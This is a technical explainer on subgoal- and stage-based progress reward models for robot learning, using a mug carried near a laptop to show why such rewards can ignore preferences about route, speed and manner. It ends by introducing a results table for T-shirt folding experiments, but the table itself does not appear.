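# Subgoal and progress reward models in robot learning, and why they miss preferences about how a task is carried out

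## What is a progress reward, and what is a preference about execution?

A progress reward is a number, computed repeatedly while a robot works, that measures how far its task has advanced. Researchers use them to train robots on jobs with many steps, such as folding clothes or assembling a model aeroplane, where a reward given only at the end provides too little guidance. A preference about execution is a wish about how the robot does the job, such as which route it takes, how fast it moves, how hard it grips, or how far it tilts what it is holding.

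A progress reward can fail to reflect a preference about execution. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug of coffee across a desk from point A to point B, and an open laptop sits on the straight line between them. The arm can move the mug over the keyboard or around the laptop. Either way, the mug ends upright at B with nothing spilled. The laptop's owner will usually prefer the detour, and whether a progress reward reflects that preference depends on what the score includes.

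### Rewards, returns and the cost of waiting for success

In reinforcement learning a robot improves by trial and error over a series of short time steps. At each step it is in some *state*, which covers the position of its joints, of the mug and of anything else that affects what happens next. It takes an *action*, for instance a small movement of the gripper, arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, or of camera images where the robot has no direct access to the state, together with the actions, in one attempt at the task. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over a trajectory:

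return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At γ = 1 a late reward counts as much as an early one. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) used γ = 0.98 for a simulated arm controlled 50 times a second, so a reward two seconds, or 100 steps, away keeps about 13 per cent of its value.

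The obvious reward for the mug task is 1 when the mug stands at B and 0 at all other times. This reward is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because a robot that begins with random movements almost never reaches B and so almost always receives 0. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, and a random choice is correct one time in ten, the robot succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. Nair and colleagues describe the difficulty as exponential in the length of the task. In one of their experiments, the arm had to lift a block to a target in the air, with a penalty at every step until the block was within 5 cm of the target. Their baseline reinforcement learning method never solved this task, since random actions rarely grasp the block. Their own method solved it with the help of 100 *demonstrations*, which are example trajectories supplied by a person, in this case by steering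 the arm in virtual reality.

A signal given at the end of a task also cannot separate an action that moved the task forward from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. An engineer can write a more frequent reward by hand, but *RARM* (2026) describes such rewards as tedious to design and poor at carrying over to other tasks. This is why researchers are interested in learning a measure of progress from data.

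### Subgoals, stages and progress

A *subgoal* is an intermediate condition on the way to finishing a task. For the mug, the subgoals might be that the gripper holds it, that it is clear of the desk, that it is above B, and that it stands at B with the gripper open. A *stage*, also called a segment or subtask, is the part of a trajectory between two subgoals. Some tasks come with subgoals. *HIRL* (2016) gives assembly as the natural case, and notes that the robot then has to know which parts it has finished. The current camera image may not show this. Zhang and colleagues observe that when a robot picks up several objects in turn, the first pick and the next one look nearly identical although the task has advanced between them.

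A *progress model* is a learned model that maps images, and usually an instruction in words, to an estimate of how far the task has advanced. On a common scale the estimate p runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The simplest progress reward pays out the change from one step to the next:

r(t) = p(t+1) − p(t)

An action that advances the task earns a positive reward, waiting earns nothing, and dropping the mug earns a negative reward equal to the progress lost. Other versions use the progress score itself as the reward, or a reward that grows as the distance to the next subgoal shrinks. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted difference γp(t+1) − p(t) to the environment's reward for completing the task. Here p acts as a *potential*, a number attached to each state whose change from step to step becomes reward.

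A progress reward's role depends on whether it is used alone or with another reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), following earlier work by Sorg, separates two roles of reward. A reward can define the task, and it can provide "bread crumbs" that help the robot learn the task efficiently. In *Event2Reward*, the completion reward defines the task and the progress term helps the robot learn it. When a progress score is the only reward, it has both roles, so a preference that never affects the score is not part of the task the robot learns.

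Researchers put progress scores to three main uses:

- **As reward in reinforcement learning.** Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, work with recorded attempts. They split each recording into short chunks of actions and reward a chunk by the discounted sum of the progress increments their model predicts over it.
- **As a weight on demonstration data.** In *behaviour cloning* a policy learns to copy the action that a demonstrator took in each state. Even a successful demonstration contains useless movements, so Cao and colleagues give each recorded action a high, intermediate or low weight according to the change in progress that goes with it.
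- **As a filter or monitor.** Zhang and colleagues list discarding poor recordings, ranking several candidate attempts and detecting failure while the robot is still working.

Anything the score leaves out is left out of all these uses too. If a model gives the two mug routes the same score, that score gives reinforcement learning no signal to favour the detour, a demonstration that crosses the laptop keeps its full weight, and a filter doesn't remove it.

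### Working out what a person wants

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as the recovery of a reward function from expert demonstrations. The robot can then train a policy on that reward. The problem has no unique answer, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which credits Ng and Russell with introducing the problem, gives three reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the one observed. Rescaling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Two rewards that differ in substance may also both make the observed behaviour optimal, and this is the difficulty in the mug example. If the laptop is in the same place in every demonstration, a dislike of passing over laptops and a liking for the left side of the desk explain the detour equally well, and the demonstrations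 can't distinguish them unless somebody moves the laptop. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs an assumption about how people's preferences produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the true relationship practically impossible to capture fully in a simple model. For example, a demonstrator who clumsily drifts over the keyboard can produce the same recording as one who doesn't mind passing over it.

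A *preference comparison* asks for less. A person, or sometimes a machine, looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing trajectory A over trajectory B depends on the rewards R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If two trajectories have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that trajectory's chance is about 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. The model therefore gives some probability to people choosing the worse trajectory by mistake, and more when the rewards are close. Training adjusts R to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between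 the rewards, so the comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward scale.

What R can express is separate from how R is learned. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study an arm that carries a cup of coffee near a laptop and a person. They compute features at every point of the trajectory, including the distance to the laptop, the height above the table and how upright the cup is, and sum the weighted features over the whole path. A person who picks a detour around the laptop over the straight route therefore gives evidence about the weight on distance to the laptop. What the person is asked also matters. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, note that if one trajectory is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which should count as better overall, and they ask for comparisons on named criteria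 instead.

### Four things to care about in one delivery

Researchers in this field have used mugs and laptops as test cases for a decade. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) compares a good trajectory for moving a mug with a bad one. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses a real robot arm in two separate tasks, one to avoid passing above a laptop and one to carry a cup upright. The delivery from A to B combines these concerns, and a person watching it may care about any of the following.

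| Concern | In the mug example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The mug stands upright at B, still full | The final state |
| Order of steps | The robot closes the laptop before it moves the mug | The sequence of completed subgoals |
| Region crossed | The mug stays out of the space above the laptop | The path between subgoals |
| Manner | The mug travels slowly and level, in a gentle grip | Speed, force and tilt along the path |

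A success reward rewards the robot for reaching the desired end state. This follows a long-standing rule of thumb in reinforcement learning, which is to reward the result and let the learner work out how to achieve it. The rule is sound as long as the person does not care how the robot does the task.

The order of subtasks is partly a matter of how the task is carried out. Suppose the robot has to close the laptop as well as move the mug. The desk ends up equally tidy whichever it does first, but closing the laptop first keeps coffee away from an open keyboard. A list of subgoals can still express this preference. Cao and colleagues give their model the subtasks in the user's preferred order and measure completion relative to that procedure. Region and manner concern what happens between subgoals, so a robot can complete every subgoal in the right order while disregarding both. These two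 are *execution preferences* in the strict sense.

The distinction between how a task is done and how it ends is not perfectly sharp. If a mug tilts far enough, it spills, and the spill is visible at the end. But the laptop's owner objects to the robot carrying the mug over the keyboard because it might spill. That objection holds even in the many runs where nothing spills and the final state shows no sign of the risk.

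The *region to avoid* and the manner of moving also depend on what the robot is carrying. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose restrictions on spatial relationships, behaviour and pose for a given scene. When the robot carries a cup of water near a laptop, it should not go above the laptop, should approach it with caution, and should not rotate the cup freely. A dry sponge may pass directly over the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) tests a similar condition, in which the robot should avoid the laptop when it carries an open cup but not when the cup is closed. The size of the region also depends on the person. Under the teaching protocol in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the person starts the arm over the middle of the laptop and moves it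 as far away as they want it to stay.

### A region as a preference and as a limit

"Keep the mug away from the laptop" can be a preference that the robot weighs against other things, such as a shorter route. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) treats zones on a map this way. People steer a mobile robot to a destination, and they differ in how strictly they want it to respect each zone and in how they rank the zones against each other. In the mug example, suppose the robot loses 2 points for each step above the laptop and 1 point for each extra step of travel. If the straight route has 4 steps above the laptop and the detour adds 10 steps, the straight route loses 8 points and the detour loses 10, so the robot takes the straight route. With a laptop penalty of 3 points per step, the straight route would lose 12 points and the robot would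 take the detour.

A hard safety limit allows no such trade-off. Control engineers define a *safe set* of states and require the robot to stay inside it at all times. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026), the safe set consists of the states in which a function h is zero or greater. Such an h is a *control barrier function* if the robot always has a command that keeps it inside the set, under a condition that limits how fast h may fall as the robot nears the boundary. Brunke and colleagues place a filter built on this principle between the incoming command and the arm, and the filter changes unsafe commands as little as possible. Under such a limit, the robot may not carry the mug over the keyboard, however much time that would save, and it cannot deliver the mug if every route to B crosses the forbidden space.

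Papers sometimes call a preference about execution a "constraint." *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a maze with a "constraint region" that the supervisor does not want the robot to enter. The robot learned to reach the goal and avoid the region from a reward fitted to 25 preference queries. Avoiding the region is therefore a learned preference, with no guarantee that the robot stays out.

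## How is a reward built from subgoals found in demonstrations?

A person or an algorithm must define the subgoals before a robot can earn a reward for reaching them. Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) finds them in a small number of demonstrations. It detects moments when the motion changes, groups those that recur across demonstrations into subgoals, and learns a reward that leads the robot from each subgoal to the next. Its successor, Sequential Windowed Inverse Reinforcement Learning (SWIRL), finds subgoals in much the same way but learns a separate reward for each stage. Other methods take the subgoals from a person or from labels on video. The features and labels used to build each of these rewards determine how much it reflects about the motion between subgoals.

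### Finding the subgoals

HIRL describes the robot and its surroundings at each time step by a list of numbers, or *features*, such as joint angles or the position of the gripper. It assumes that within one stage these features follow a simple linear rule:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + noise

The matrix A stays the same during a stage and changes when the next stage begins. For example, an arm follows one rule while it moves freely towards a mug and another while it lifts the mug. *HIRL* justifies this assumption by noting that important events, such as contact with an object, often coincide with changes in motion.

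The algorithm cuts each demonstration into short overlapping windows, pools the windows from all demonstrations, and fits a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters. It then assigns each window to its most likely cluster and marks a *transition* wherever two successive windows fall into different clusters. It does not need to work out A to do this.

Some transitions are accidental, such as when a demonstrator hesitates. A second round of clustering therefore finds groups of transitions that lie close together in space and time across the demonstrations. Each group becomes a subgoal, with a mean μ at its centre and a covariance that sets the size and shape of the region around it. This procedure is called *transition state clustering*. Berkeley Automation's *Transition State Clustering* presents it as a way to segment recordings of robotic surgery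 without choosing the number of segments in advance. SWIRL found four segments in 15 demonstrations of a surgical robot pulling a sheet of gauze flat, which correspond to reaching, grasping, lifting and straightening.

The method depends on demonstrators performing the steps of a task in a similar order. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), a review of the field, describes this as assuming a partly consistent order of actions. SWIRL is stricter and keeps a cluster only if every demonstration contributes at least one transition to it.

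How SWIRL selects subgoals affects which preferences the reward can capture. If every demonstrator carries the mug around the laptop and turns sharply at the same corner, the turn may itself become a subgoal. If half go left and half go right, SWIRL drops both turns because neither appears in all the demonstrations. A wide, smooth curve may produce no transition at all.

### Keeping a record of subgoals already reached

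The subgoals come in a fixed order, so the robot needs a record of which ones it has reached. *HIRL* gives the example of a grid world with two goals separated by a narrow passage. The robot earns the reward at the second goal only if it has already visited the first, so the right move inside the passage depends on whether it has made that visit. A policy based only on the robot's position has to choose the same move in both cases, and ordinary reinforcement learning performs poorly on this task.

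HIRL solves this by adding a list v of k flags to the state, one for each subgoal. Each flag changes from 0 to 1 when the robot enters its subgoal's region, provided the previous flag is already 1. With three subgoals, v goes from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0), then (1,1,0) and finally (1,1,1). The robot could store its whole history instead, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

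The flags record which subgoals the robot has reached, in order, but not the route it took. They are the same whether the mug passes over the laptop or around it, so any difference in reward between the two routes must come from the features.

### Distance to the current subgoal

With the subgoals and flags in place, the simplest reward is the negative squared distance to the current subgoal:

R(s) = −‖f(s) − μⱼ‖²

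Here f(s) is the list of features in state s, j is the first subgoal the robot has not yet reached, and μⱼ is the centre of that subgoal's cluster. *HIRL* includes this reward as a simplified alternative to its main method.

If the features contain only the mug's position, this reward favours the wrong route, which passes over the laptop. Suppose the current subgoal is B, 60 cm from A, and the laptop sits halfway between them. When the mug is directly above the laptop, it is 30 cm from B, so that step earns −900. When the mug is at the same halfway point but 40 cm to the side, it is 50 cm from B, and the step earns −2,500. The detour also takes more steps at the same speed, which lowers its total reward further.

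HIRL's main method learns the reward from the demonstrations. It uses *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. The method searches for the reward under which the observed demonstrations are most probable. HIRL writes this reward as a weighted sum of the features and the flags:

R(s, v) = θ₁·f(s) + θ₂·v

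A feature can describe how the robot moves as well as where it ends up. If the designer includes the feature "the mug is above the laptop", the method can learn a negative weight for it. But the feature weights θ₁ in this formula are the same in every stage, and reaching a subgoal only adds a constant to the reward. The formula therefore can't express a rule that applies only while the robot is carrying the mug, unless a single feature already combines the rule's condition with whether the robot is carrying the mug.

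*HIRL* tests the method on simulated parallel parking. A car must stop between two obstacles, within 15 degrees of the correct orientation. It earns a reward of 1 for success, and the attempt ends if it hits an obstacle or fails to park within 200 steps. The simulator randomly disturbs the steering. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate subgoals, which correspond to positioning the car and orienting it before reversing. The car then learned to park using *Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action. After 1,250 attempts, it parked successfully 93 per cent of the time. A baseline without subgoals reached 60 per cent, and a policy copied directly from the demonstrations reached 17 per cent.

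In a harder version, the car could not observe its own speed, so its state did not show whether it was pulling up or backing in. *HIRL* compares four rewards on this version. The second column gives the highest expected reward at any point in training, which here equals the probability of parking successfully. The third gives the total expected reward over training, so a higher total means faster learning.

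| Reward used for training | Best expected reward | Total over training |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward, no subgoals | 0.311 | 27.4 |
| Learned reward, no subgoals | 0.444 | 33.1 |
| Distance to the current subgoal | 0.934 | 123.1 |
| HIRL's learned reward with subgoals | 0.958 | 333.9 |

The plain distance reward came close to HIRL's best result, although training was much slower. The subgoals and the record of progress accounted for most of the success in parking the car. The test provides little information about how the car is driven, because any route that ends in a parked car without a collision counts as a success.

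Subgoals do not always help. *HIRL* includes a maze with only one path from start to finish, where the extra flags slowed learning by 60 per cent compared with inverse reinforcement learning alone. In a pinball simulation, every bounce off an obstacle changed the motion, so the algorithm produced too many segments.

### What SWIRL's local costs can express

SWIRL gives each segment its own reward:

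Rᵢ(s) = −(s − μᵢ)ᵀ Cᵢ (s − μᵢ)

In this formula, s is the list of features, μᵢ is the centre of the next subgoal, and Cᵢ is a matrix of weights for segment i. If Cᵢ gives every feature the same weight and no weight to combinations of features, the formula reduces to squared distance. Otherwise, it can penalize a departure from μᵢ in one feature more than an equal departure in another.

SWIRL can set the weights for each segment either by applying maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to that segment separately or by taking the inverse of the covariance matrix of its states. Under the second method, a feature that barely varied in the demonstrations gets a large weight, so the robot loses a lot of reward if it lets that feature vary. Suppose one feature measures the distance from a reference path. If the demonstrators follow that path closely in the first segment and ignore it in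 the second, the cost for the first segment will penalise leaving the path more heavily than the cost for the second.

SWIRL's local costs can therefore depend on more than spatial distance to a subgoal. In the parking task, the first stage's cost penalised the car for departing from the demonstrators' speeds, so SWIRL learned a preference about how the car is driven from the demonstrations.

An experiment on cutting gauze gives a clearer example, because the path matters to the task. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, used the da Vinci surgical robot to test whether demonstrations of straight cuts would carry over to curved ones. The robot had to move to the start of a marked line and then cut along it. In five demonstrations, a person guided the arm by hand along straight lines. The features were the tool's position and its distance from the line in the camera image. SWIRL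 found two segments in the demonstrations. Its reward for the first drew the tool to the starting point, and the reward for the second put most of the weight on staying close to the line.

A trial counted as a success if the tool started within 1 cm of the right place and never strayed more than 1 cm from the line. The robot succeeded in 11 of 15 trials on mixed straight and curved lines. Two failures came from imprecise positioning or tracking, and two from the gauze deforming. The average tracking error was 0.21 cm on straight lines, 0.38 cm on curves with a 3.5 cm radius, and 2.44 cm on curves with a 1.5 cm radius. A policy copied directly from the demonstrations had an error of 1.21 cm on the curves with a 3.5 cm radius. The robot could follow a new curve because one of its features measured distance from the line, wherever the line was.

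Some rewards built from subgoals can therefore take the path into account. SWIRL can express a preference about the path if the designer supplies a feature for it and the demonstrations show it, but the shape of the cost imposes further limits. The reward is highest at the subgoal and never rises as the features move away from it in a straight line. So if the mug's position is the only feature, no choice of Cᵢ can add a separate patch of high cost above the laptop.

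Adding a feature that is 1 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere solves this. Its value at B is 0, so the formula can penalize every step the robot takes above the laptop. A feature for distance to the laptop works less well. If B is 40 cm from the laptop, that feature gives the same penalty at 10 cm as at 70 cm, although only 10 cm would worry the laptop's owner.

The covariance rule also treats consistency as a sign of importance. If demonstrators pass the laptop on both sides, the mug's position varies widely and gets a small weight, even though nobody carried it over the laptop. If the arm happens to hold the mug at the same height every time, height gets a large weight that nobody intended. The 0-or-1 feature for being above the laptop equals 0 in every good demonstration, so the covariance matrix has no inverse unless the designer adds a small constant.

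A reward with richer features can handle the laptop case. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot that learns to hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics. Its reward uses about 95 binary features, including distances to objects, the orientation of the gripper and whether an object is electronic. The designers had to anticipate what people might care about before the robot could learn how much weight to give it. SWIRL also needs the right features chosen in advance, because between two subgoals it keeps only what those features measure, summarised as a centre and a set of weights.

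### Subgoals supplied by a person

A person who knows the task may be able to name its subgoals directly. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Shen (2018) start with one or two complete demonstrations and ask the person to mark the critical states, such as the doorway when a robot has to move between rooms. The robot then attempts each part of the task in turn. If it exceeds the minimum number of steps by more than a set allowance (5 to 20 steps, depending on difficulty), the person demonstrates that part again. The robot learns a reward from these demonstrations and its own failures.

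Pan and Shen tested this on three grid worlds and a simulated parking task with about 5,000 states. People chose the subgoals, but a shortest-path algorithm generated the demonstrations. In the parking task, their method needed fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to bring the robot close to the minimum number of steps. Randomly chosen subgoals worked on a 12-by-12 grid but failed on a 16-by-16 grid, so the choice of subgoals mattered.

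Pan and Shen formally define subgoals as the states shared by every possible trajectory from the start to the goal. Under this definition, no point on the mug's detour can be a subgoal, because the mug could also reach the goal by passing over the laptop. They also describe a looser criterion, which counts a state as a subgoal if nearly every expert trajectory includes it. A point on the detour would qualify if all the experts went through it.

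The demonstrations also contain information about the route, since the learned reward tends to be higher for states that demonstrators visit often. A person who demonstrates the detour could therefore influence the reward between subgoals. These tests could not show whether that happens, because the demonstrations were shortest paths and so showed no preference for a longer, safer route.

### Subtask labels on video as a reward

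HIRL and SWIRL work with short lists of measurements, and SWIRL would have difficulty with camera images. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) proposes REDS, which learns from video without any record of the robot's actions. Each frame has a numerical label for the current subtask. In the mug task, the label might be 1 while the arm reaches for the mug, 2 while it carries the mug and 3 once the mug is at B. Because the number goes up as the robot completes subtasks, Kim and colleagues treat it as the true reward.

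Comparing the learned reward with the labels number by number would be misleading, since even a rescaled reward leads to the same best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) to compare rewards without this problem. EPIC also ignores *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted change in a potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ and leaves the best policies unchanged. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number therefore have an EPIC distance of 0, as *STARC* (2023) explains. This makes EPIC a *pseudometric*, which, unlike a true metric, can be 0 for two things that are not identical (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

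*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) divides the calculation into two stages. The first stage removes the effect of shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E stands for an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random from chosen distributions. The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

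D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites.

In REDS the reward depends only on what the camera shows, so its standard form is the reward minus its average. Subtracting this constant doesn't change the correlation, so this part of the training in effect makes the predicted reward rise and fall with the subtask label.

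The labels stay constant within a subtask, so a reward that matched them closely would give the robot no guidance between completing one subtask and the next. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second training term, which trains the model to give later frames of an expert video a higher reward than earlier ones, by a small margin. Later models such as SARM estimate progress within a stage more directly.

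A third term teaches the model to recognise the current subtask, since nobody labels the frames while the robot practises. Each subtask has a short text description, such as "a robot arm grabbing the coffee cup". The term is a *contrastive loss*, which trains the model to represent a video clip with numbers that are closer to those for its own subtask's description than to those for the others. During practice, the model picks the subtask whose description best matches the last few frames, with a small bias towards earlier subtasks, and computes the reward for that subtask.

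This method identifies the subtask from recent images instead of using HIRL's explicit flags. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that subtasks with similar images and descriptions may receive the wrong reward. A model trained only on expert videos identified the subtask correctly in 94 per cent of cases on new expert videos, but in 71 per cent on poorer attempts. Further training on a learning robot's attempts raised the second figure to 91 per cent.

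Kim and colleagues tested REDS on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 expert demonstrations per task. Robots trained with REDS needed fewer attempts to learn than robots trained with the other learned rewards. On some tasks, including opening a drawer and pulling a coffee cup, they also did better than robots trained with Meta-World's hand-written reward.

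The harder test used a real robot to attach one leg to a table, a task from the FurnitureBench assembly benchmark. The robot learned from 300 expert demonstrations and then practised for 150 attempts. With REDS, the average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 2.45, still fewer than half of the six that Kim and colleagues list for this assembly. The average rose from 1.10 to 1.25 with VIPER, which uses a video model's predictions as reward, and from 1.05 to 1.10 with DrS, which trains a separate classifier for each subtask and needed a person to identify the current subtask.

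Kim and colleagues also measured how closely the learned reward, REDS, matched the labels on new recordings of the table task. Its EPIC distance from the labels was 0.07, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99. The other learned rewards had distances between 0.60 and 0.70. On four Meta-World tasks, the distance between REDS and the hand-written rewards was 0.47 to 0.54.

Matching the labels closely is useful only for what the labels contain. In the coffee cup task, the first subtask is complete when the open gripper is close enough to the cup. The second is complete when the cup is within 0.07 units of its target, and the third, holding the cup there, uses the same distance. None of these conditions depends on the cup's tilt or speed, or on what it passes on the way.

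Training can count a wanted penalty as an error. Suppose a video of the mug task has eight frames labelled 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the mug is above the laptop in the fourth and fifth. A reward equal to the labels has an EPIC distance of 0 from them. Subtracting one point for each frame above the laptop gives a reward of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, which has a correlation of 0.85 with the labels and an EPIC distance of 0.27. The laptop's owner would choose the second reward, but this part of the training favours the first. EPIC distinguishes between the two rewards, so the problem is that the labels leave out the penalty.

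The reward may still pick up some information about the route by accident. When REDS automatically labels a practice attempt, it checks how well the images match the description of the current subtask. If the match falls below a threshold, it marks the subtask as failed and gives the rest of the attempt that subtask's label. If every expert moved the mug around the laptop, an image of the mug above the laptop might look unusual enough to fail the check. But a harmless detour on the other side of the desk could fail too, because the check responds to unfamiliar images.

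## How do stage-based models score progress inside a subtask?

REDS gives nearly the same reward to every frame of a subtask, so its score rises mostly in steps. The score from SARM (Stage-Aware Reward Modeling) rises gradually from 0 to 1. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed SARM mainly to train robots to fold T-shirts. People mark where each subtask starts and ends in a set of videos, and a formula turns these marks into a progress label for every frame. The model then learns to predict the labels from images. Later models define the stages differently, so one model can cover many tasks.

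### Turning marked subtasks into labels

The simplest progress label is the share of the video that has elapsed, so frame 300 of 1,000 gets 0.3. This can work for a short task of predictable length, such as picking up a cup, but it works badly for folding a T-shirt, because a crumpled shirt can take a few seconds or a few minutes to flatten. Suppose two people each take 10 seconds to bring the shirt to the centre of the table and 70 seconds to fold it and put it away, but one flattens it in 20 seconds and the other in 120. The moment the shirt lies flat gets 30/100 = 0.3 in the first video and 130/200 = 0.65 in the second. Chen, Yu and colleagues report that labels for a fully flattened shirt can range from 0.2 to 0.8, so the model learns from contradictory examples.

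SARM avoids this by giving each subtask boundary the same label in every video. Annotators watch the video from the overhead camera and record the first and last frame of each subtask. They discard videos that are missing any prescribed subtask, and videos with a serious mistake, such as an arm hitting the table hard, aren't used for training. SARM then calculates the average share of a video that each subtask takes. In the coarser of two annotation schemes, grabbing the shirt takes 5 per cent, moving it to the centre 5 per cent, flattening it 25 per cent, folding it 55 per cent and putting it in the corner 10 per cent. Flattening therefore always starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.35, so the flat shirt gets 0.35 in both videos.

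Within a subtask, the label rises in a straight line with the frame number:

y(t) = P + α · (t − s) / (e − s)

Here s and e are the first and last frames of the subtask, α is its average share, and P is the total share of the subtasks before it.

Suppose that in the mug task, gripping and lifting the mug takes 30 per cent of an average video, transport 50 per cent and putting it down 20 per cent. Transport lasts 40 frames when the robot carries the mug over the laptop and 60 when it carries the mug around it. The labels are as follows, with frames counted from the start of transport.

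| Point in transport | Frame, over the laptop | Frame, around the laptop | Progress within the stage | Progress over the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One quarter | 10 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Midpoint | 20 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| End | 40 | 60 | 1 | 0.80 |

At the midpoint, the mug is above the keyboard on one route and well to the side of it on the other, but both frames get a label of 0.5. The formula uses only frame numbers, so the mug's position doesn't affect the label.

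Interpolation also means that progress inside each stage is still measured by elapsed time. If a demonstrator spends half of the flattening stage dropping the shirt and picking it up again, the label climbs steadily throughout. *STARE-VLA* (2025) avoids this by calculating progress within a stage from geometric quantities such as displacement and alignment. It divides picking and placing into reaching, grasping, transport and placing. Geometry would not necessarily help the laptop's owner, because a score based on the distance left to B would favour the route that passes over the laptop, as HIRL's plain distance reward does.

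### Two estimators and one score

SARM predicts these labels without the annotators' marks. Its input is the first image of the attempt, eight recent images taken a second apart, and the robot's joint positions. A *stage estimator* calculates a probability for each stage and selects the most likely one. A second estimator takes that stage and the images and predicts how far the robot has got within the stage, from 0 to 1. SARM uses this number in the formula above in place of the elapsed share of the stage. If the selected stage is flattening and the second estimator predicts 0.6, the score is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25. If the stage estimator wrongly selects folding, the score will be at least 0.35, whatever the second estimator predicts.

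Because demonstrations nearly always move forward, a model could learn to predict progress from elapsed time instead of from what the scene shows. To prevent this, Chen, Yu and colleagues add examples in which the last few frames run backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. A version trained without these examples predicted progress on human demonstrations just as well, but it scored the robot's own failed attempts too high.

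In a test on 36 real folding attempts, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed, SARM's scores put 35 in the right category. The version without reversed frames got 30 right, and ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from elapsed-time labels, got 27. In one failed attempt, the robot had almost finished folding the shirt when it crumpled it and then put it in the corner. SARM's score reflected the failure, while ReWiND gave the final state a high score.

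### Weighting demonstrations by progress

Chen, Yu and colleagues use SARM mainly to decide which parts of a large, uneven set of demonstrations a robot should copy. Their method, *Reward-Aligned Behavior Cloning* (RA-BC), looks at chunks of 25 actions, which last a little under a second. It subtracts the progress score at the start of the chunk from the score at the end and turns the gain r into a weight w:

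- if r is negative, w = 0 and the robot does not learn from the chunk
- if r is above a threshold κ, w = 1
- if r lies between 0 and κ, w = (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the gains. The T-shirt experiments used a threshold of 0.01. Chen, Yu and colleagues say this corresponds to finishing the whole task in about a minute and a half, which only the fastest 5 per cent of demonstrations did. A chunk's weight therefore depends on how quickly it moves the task forward.

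This can count against the mug's detour. If the model reproduces the table's labels exactly, a chunk within the transport stage gains 25/40 × 0.5 = 0.313 on the route over the laptop and 25/60 × 0.5 = 0.208 on the detour. Both gains are far above the T-shirt threshold of 0.01, so both routes would get full weight with that threshold. But the mug task is much shorter, so a designer who again wanted to give only the fastest demonstrations full weight would have to raise the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a mean gain of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the route over the laptop keeps its full weight and the detour gets (0.208 − 0.12) / 0.20 = 0.44.

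For the folding experiments, Chen, Yu and colleagues collected 200 hours of demonstrations with a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned four policies from π0, an existing general-purpose robot policy. Two policies copied demonstrations without weighting them, one using the full set and one using the 20 hours of demonstrations that each lasted under two minutes. The other two used RA-BC on the full set, with scores from either ReWiND or SARM. Each policy made 12 attempts per task, four with each of three shirts. To succeed, the robot had to leave the shirt neatly folded in the corner within three minutes if the shirt started flat, or five minutes if it started crumpled. The table gives the results after 40,000 training steps.

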